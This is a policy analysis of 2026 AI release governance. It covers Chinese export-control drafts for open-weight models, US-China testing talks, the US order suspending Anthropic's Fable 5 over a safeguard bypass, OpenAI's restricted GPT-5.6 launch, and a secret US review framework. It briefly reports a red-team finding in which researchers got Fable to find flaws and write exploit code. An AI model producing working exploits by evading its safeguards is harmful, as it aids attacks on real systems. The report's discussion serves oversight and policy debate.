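In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments through an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers, much as American companies had promised the White House. The commitments did not set a capability level above which a company would keep its weights closed. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. These steps were more concrete, but each company followed its own rules.

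Chinese scholars have begun to propose firmer limits. At a meeting held by a court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested sorting open-source AI into tiers. Developers would only have to register ordinary technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls, and developers would normally not publish technology that bears on national security. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as any whose weights would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Western critics of open release ask for similar limits.

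Reuters revealed on 7 July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussions to concern about what the models can do in a cyberattack. That is more plausible than a fear of dissidents. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press that officials feel secure against dissidents because getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance.

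An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has better models. This argument is fair for large campaigns but weaker for a single intrusion, which may need only one copy of a model and a few days of rented chips.

### The draft controls of October 2026

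On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026) lists 23 of them under AI. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters, which would include K3 if Moonshot had not already published it. The table follows the ministry's answers to reporters, which Wallstreetcn (2026) reprinted in full.

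| What a Chinese company wants to do | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Forbidden |
| Export a model trained on China's core state data | Forbidden |
| Export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws | Needs a licence |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Needs a licence |
| Run a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
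| Publish a restricted model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sell access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Export technology that is already public | No licence |

The draft is lenient on open weights. A company would need a real licence to install a large model for one bank in Singapore, but could publish the same model to the whole world with a licence that the ministry says it would grant practically on request. This is the wrong way round for preventing misuse, because the bank is easy to identify and hold responsible. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because China would keep some control over valuable private deals while its open models continued to spread.

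The forbidden items could matter more than the size limit. A model that is good at programming can usually also write malicious code and look for software flaws, so officials would have to decide when a general-purpose model counts as technology for either purpose. A broad reading could cover nearly every frontier model, while a narrow one would cover only specialised hacking tools and still let a developer publish a model like K3.1 Pro.

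Commentators disagree about whether China will keep its frontier models open. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now.

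The evidence so far best fits the last view. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion parameters, on 4 November, during the public consultation. But even if licences are automatic, a developer would have to tell the ministry before publishing, and officials who disliked a particular model could make the next approval less automatic. The West has no equivalent checkpoint for Chinese models, so anyone who wants dangerous weights kept closed should hope that Beijing keeps the licence requirement and uses it for safety.

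Export law fits open release poorly, as the temporary rules show. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register each transfer, including the recipient's name and the country, but a company that uploads weights for anyone to download has no specific recipient to name.

### International testing and talks with China

Governments already have a forum for comparing their tests. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so each team could run its own copy. They tested general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The aim was to learn to test together, and little of the exercise concerned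 weapons. An exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, including their role in fraud and hacking.

The network can agree on how to measure a danger, but it cannot delay a release. China was also not among its founders, so the makers of most leading open models answer to a government outside the network. The British and American institutes cooperated to test K3, a Chinese model, without China's participation.

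After a summit in Beijing, the United States and China both signalled interest in working together on AI "guardrails". Loke and Casper note that, according to American media, the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-government groups was one of three AI topics planned for the meeting. In September the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

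The incident channel could be useful for open models if both sides are willing to use it. If American investigators found that a modified version of K3 had been used in attacks on power companies, they could send China the model file's digital fingerprint, and Chinese hosting companies could look for it. China could do the same with a model from Meta. This would make the dangerous version harder to find and rent.

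### Shared tests as a first step

Loke and Casper think open-weight models are an unusually good subject for cooperation between countries that distrust each other. Anyone can download the weights and examine them, so neither government has to trust the other's reports or let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and a disaster involving one model would turn the public against the others. Loke and Casper suggest starting with regular meetings, without a treaty, where technical experts from both countries, advised by leading developers, would compare concerns and methods. The experts might later agree on standards for high-risk open models.

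The two governments could start with a small exercise. They might pick one American and one Chinese model whose weights are already public, so that neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model. They would check that they have identical files and agree on a set of hacking tasks that are no longer secret. Each side would then fine-tune both models to be as dangerous as it could, and the two would exchange scores. If the Americans got 60 and the Chinese 35 with the same model, one team would have missed something, and both would learn that a single team's reassuring result deserves little trust.

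The two countries would learn most by testing models before release, but that is when each has the strongest reason to keep them private. Published weights also do not show whether a company has withheld a better model.

The most informative tests are secret, partly because a government's hacking tasks reveal something about how it would break into a network. Tests shared between two governments would therefore have to leave out the most dangerous abilities, at least at first. A model that passed them could still be unsafe, and either government might cite the result to defend releasing it.

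Rivalry may be the hardest obstacle. China leads in open models and the United States in closed ones, so a strict limit on open weights alone would hurt China much more. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted to remove cheap competitors, especially after American officials talked about sanctions and theft over the summer. American officials worry about losing control over the open models that much of the world builds on. Loke and Casper accept that each side will be tempted to use safety standards against the other. China would more easily accept a limit that was based on dangerous abilities, applied to both countries' open models, and came with a promise to protect closed weights from theft.

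*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes, as a long-term goal, a neutral international agency whose assessments every government would accept. Such an agency is far off because it would need agreed tests, and CNAS warns that governments still lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities.

Still, China has a strong interest in preventing misuse of published models. Its commerce ministry justified the October draft partly by citing the danger that AI-written malware could be used against critical infrastructure, and an attacker can use a downloaded copy of K3 against a hospital in Shanghai as easily as against one in Chicago. If the talks collapsed, little of the work spent comparing tests of published models would be wasted, since each government needs those results for its own defence.

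## Government pressure, secrecy and company influence

The US government has no general power to stop even an American developer from releasing a model, but in June 2026 it took two of Anthropic's best models off the market in one evening. Voluntary cooperation fails when officials make the consequences of refusing so severe that no company would risk them. It also fails when companies shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Critics saw both failures in American policy that summer.

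### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards before the launch.

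At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export-control letter that led it to switch off both models for everyone. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, and did not explain the danger in any detail. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over public records, the company had ninety minutes to comply.

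A report on Fable by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, defending the government, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the researchers' technique could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

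Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the exploit demonstration, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could, including the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

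### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it now needs a licence, without consulting the public first. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from all countries. The other allows temporary controls on new technology that is essential to national security.

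American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not the technology itself, because the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument would probably fail, because the rule on exports to foreigners inside the country does not cover the runnable version of a program, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it.

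Rozenshtein finds the government's legal case more plausible. Some answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology in their own right. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export rules to remote use of American technology, presumably because its members thought existing law did not go that far. On 23 June, a company called Legion LegalTech sued over the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

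The legal doubts would be smaller for a letter telling an American developer not to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them does receive the technology.

### The terms on which access returned

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter did not mention Fable, and that officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

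Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Spencer Fane, the letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or give the company a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

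Anthropic's own list of promises was longer. It promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to official testing, and share its misuse reports before publishing them. It had also trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

Most of these promises are sensible, and some would belong in a good law. But they bind only Anthropic, and they are poor evidence of what a company would agree to freely, because Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market.

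The episode could weaken voluntary testing. Anthropic had let the government attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this did not protect it three days after the launch. Other developers may conclude that early cooperation benefits them little. Companies may also become more careful about sharing warnings. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had little reason to want Fable shut down, but a less friendly competitor now knows that reporting a jailbreak can get a rival's service shut down.

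CAISI's position also became more awkward. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional hearing that the order had not gone through the interdepartmental review that ordinary licence applications get. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Kessler was asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments happen elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. Developers may be less willing to give models without safeguards to CAISI if its findings can lead the Commerce Department to issue an order within hours.

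### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before Anthropic's dispute was over, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected to release it in steps, though not such small ones. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the launch on 26 June was limited to around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI publicly described a smaller role for the government, saying it had shared the names of participants with it. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, add that the company described the process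 as sending names and receiving feedback.

OpenAI said it accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wider release. But its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. In the company's own tests, the model did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking. It found flaws in two browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack without help.

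That release came on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The 13-day delay was short, but it could have done some good if the first partners used the time to repair their software. It is hard to tell whether they did, because the government did not publish the list of partners or its reasons for choosing them.

### Licensing in practice

Several critics from different political camps think the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that the government was turning old legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, calls the system informal licensing with no consistent rules. In August Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the US testing framework a "de facto licensing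 regime" (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still used a similar label in October.

They compare what the government can do with what a licensing authority does. Companies show their models to officials before release, officials can ask for limits, and a company that refuses has good reason to expect a penalty. Spencer Fane concludes that an export-control order makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice, because violating the order carries criminal penalties.

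The government responds that the June executive order rules out any licensing requirement and that developers choose whether to take part. OpenAI also called its restriction voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. But Kessler made this position difficult to defend. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they do not follow the order's process.

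Some facts favor the government's side. No law requires developers to submit their models, and many less advanced developers will probably never hear from the reviewers. Forlini (2026) notes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release without any reported threat. Fable and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by the second week of July.

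The arrangement works much like licensing for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not for most other developers. These two leading companies also lack what a licence applicant normally gets, such as a written standard, reasons for a refusal and someone to appeal to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all.

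Pressure of this kind has little effect on open models once they are public, which may push customers toward them. A hospital that had built a service on Fable lost it on a Friday evening without warning, but a downloaded model would have kept running. In response, the law firm Spencer Fane suggests that companies require suppliers to show they can switch to another model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells clients to list every system that might use a restricted one. Some of those clients will choose open weights as the backup, and if many do, heavy-handed control of closed models will have moved work to models that nobody can monitor.

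### Who has read the framework

The US testing framework was supposed to replace these improvised decisions with a regular process. When the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, an official said the material was unclassified but that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Reports differ on how much larger this group was. Forlini mentions a variety of smaller companies, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* cites a Semafor report that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Axios' *White House plans to keep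 AI framework under wraps* (2026) refers to several meetings that day, so different companies may have heard different things.

Smaller developers complained that they could not prepare for rules they had not read. The framework exempts open-weight models, but companies that work with them did not know whether they could volunteer a model for review, and they feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. That fear is reasonable, because a hospital's purchasing manager who cannot judge a model's safety may well choose the one that federal experts have examined, even if it did not have to meet any standard.

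On 9 September, 28 organisations sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, led the letter. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could enable "regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write a law on the same subject without seeing what the administration had done.

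Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government's first release, later that month, ran to 132 pages but revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the White House's cyber office listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one. They include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

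The government cited three legal exemptions to withhold the framework. One protects classified information, but citing it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Another protects material that other laws keep secret. The third covers internal deliberations, which seems a weak reason to withhold a finished document that officials have already shown to outside companies.

### Whether the leading laboratories captured the rules

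Critics can fairly say that companies influenced the rules. The leading laboratories had better access than anyone else, and the rules became lighter as they took shape, with a much shorter review than in the May draft of the order. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, The Guardian reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied the president against a draft.

It is less clear that OpenAI and Anthropic got rules that protect them from competition. As described, the framework burdens the most advanced closed models, which are theirs, and spares everyone else. A government captured by these companies would also be unlikely to switch off Anthropic's best product three days after its launch. The charge of seeking protection fits Anthropic's proposals to Congress better, because mandatory tests for all capable models would also apply to its open competitors. Even there, a company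 can want a rule for both selfish and honest reasons, and its motives do not determine whether the rule is good.

A company that works closely with the government can receive both favours and threats from the same officials. OpenAI helped to shape the review process and also had to submit its customer list for review. A company in that position may hesitate to criticise the process in public, so the public may not hear about its faults from the people who know them best.

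### Chip makers and the exemption for open models

Companies that profit from open models most clearly got what they wanted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and President Trump in the week before the August briefing, according to the Daily Signal. The framework, dated the Friday of that week, exempts open models. Nvidia's staff also attended the briefing, where participants discussed open models.

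Forkast describes the exemption as a subsidy, because developers who publish their weights avoid the 30-day delay and the cost of preparing for federal evaluators. Nvidia benefits both from publishing open models and from selling chips to the many companies that run them. Cloud companies have more mixed interests. Microsoft and Amazon earn money when customers rent machines to run open models, but they also sell access to closed ones, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

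The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Nvidia's lobbying produced the exemption. Officials may have intended it all along, since there are serious arguments for exempting open models and many small developers with no lobbyists also benefit. Dated drafts would largely settle the matter by showing whether the exemption was there before Huang's visit, but the public has none. By contrast, outsiders could read successive drafts of the European Code of Practice and see which passages changed after companies complained.

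Critics of closed laboratories and critics of chip makers can point to meetings and commercial motives, but they cannot compare what a company asked for with what it received.

### What has to stay secret

Secrecy also leads people to suspect coercion and makes that suspicion harder to disprove. Anthropic said other models could do everything described in Amazon's report, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable ones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had broken with Anthropic earlier in the year, celebrated the order. Some people concluded that the government was punishing a company it disliked. With a published standard, officials could have shown that Fable crossed it and GPT-5.5 did not, or Anthropic could have shown that officials had acted out of dislike.

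People familiar with the August briefing told the Daily Signal that supporters of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. The changing text is a weak reason, since agencies often publish draft rules and can date each version. National security is a strong reason to keep some parts of the scheme secret. The Next Web makes the best case for this, arguing that a full description of the review would show hostile states what the government checks and what it misses. But knowing who conducts the review and how long it takes would hardly help an attacker.

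De Mooy (2026) offers export rules as a useful precedent in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. For decades, the government has published the encryption key length and processor speed at which a product needs an export licence, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. The table applies this division between public thresholds and classified methods to the US testing framework.

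| Part of the scheme | Security reason for secrecy | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and detailed results | Strong; they could teach attackers and help developers to cheat | The general subjects of the tests |
| Which models are covered | Partial; developers could aim just below an exact limit | The types of dangerous ability, and a simple screen that tells a developer to ask |
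| Names of trusted partners | Partial; a thief would know where to look for the model | The criteria for choosing them, and how many there are of each kind |
| Deadlines | None | When the clock starts, how long it runs and what happens at the end |
| Outcomes | Weak once a decision has taken effect | The decision and a short reason |
| Appeals | None | Who hears them, and how quickly |

Protect Democracy has asked for the names of the partners, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. The request for names is the only one to which the government has a fair reply. Even so, a company that applied to be a partner and was rejected should at least learn which requirement it did not meet.

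The public may also be getting less information about models. De Mooy cites a report that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI and UK AISI still published their results on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. If the administration publicised the faults of foreign models but not those of American ones, buyers would get a distorted picture.

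### Proposed remedies

De Mooy accepts that the government should review frontier models before release and focuses on how it should do so. Developers should be able to predict before training ends whether a model will need a review. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, release to a limited group, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. They would give written reasons for each decision.

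The review would also have a time limit, and the developer could release the model once it expired. That default suits a closed model because the government can still act after release, as it did with Fable. It would be dangerous for open weights, if the framework ever covered them. A better rule would let the developer offer an open model as an online service if its review ran over, while a second, shorter deadline ran for the weights. Officials would have to invoke a legal power and explain why if they wanted to hold the weights back beyond that second deadline.

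De Mooy wants developers to be able to appeal to a different authority from the one that made the decision. Appeals need to be fast because an ordinary court case can last longer than a model stays at the frontier. The Fable dispute was largely about whether other models could do what Fable had done. A small panel of experts with security clearances could have tested this within days by rerunning Amazon's prompts on several models. Anthropic might have lost, but its customers would have known by the following week why the model was gone.

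De Mooy asks the government to publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and to give prompt public notice whenever a review ends in a restriction. If officials failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would be notified, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it.

Publishing the rules would not be enough to prevent capture, because the companies with the most lobbyists would still have the most say in writing them. An advisory group with reserved seats would help. Nvidia and Meta should not fill all the seats for open developers, since a university laboratory and a hosting company such as Hugging Face have different interests from a chip maker. Civil-society groups would need money for technical staff, and a few members would need security clearances so that someone outside government and industry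 could check that the secret tests made sense. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would go further and move oversight from the national security agencies to a civilian one. Civilian oversight would be easier to question, though the reviewers would still need the NSA's knowledge of hacking.

People also move between the government and the companies, and an official who hopes to join a laboratory may be reluctant to annoy it. Other industries usually handle this with a waiting period, but a strict one would make it hard to hire testers, because few people can test frontier models and most of them have worked for a developer. The rule could vary by job. A tester who came from OpenAI might stay away from OpenAI's models for a year and work on other companies' models, while a senior official who decides on releases might be barred from joining a reviewed company for two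 years.

Such rules would miss people who influence policy from outside government. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Hoover proposal for a partnership between the state and AI companies, will become its chief global affairs officer. The appointment is not improper, but it is a reason for advisers and people who write policy proposals to disclose their ties to companies, including any job they are negotiating.

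The agencies could adopt most of these remedies without a new law, starting by publishing the seven pages. They could not credibly promise to stop using export-control letters as a threat, because a later official could break the promise privately, just as Commerce acted privately in June. Congress would have to decide whether those letters may apply to the use of a model and, if so, on what evidence and for how long. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process since the day it received its letter, and Rozenshtein, who found the government's legal case plausible, also wants one.
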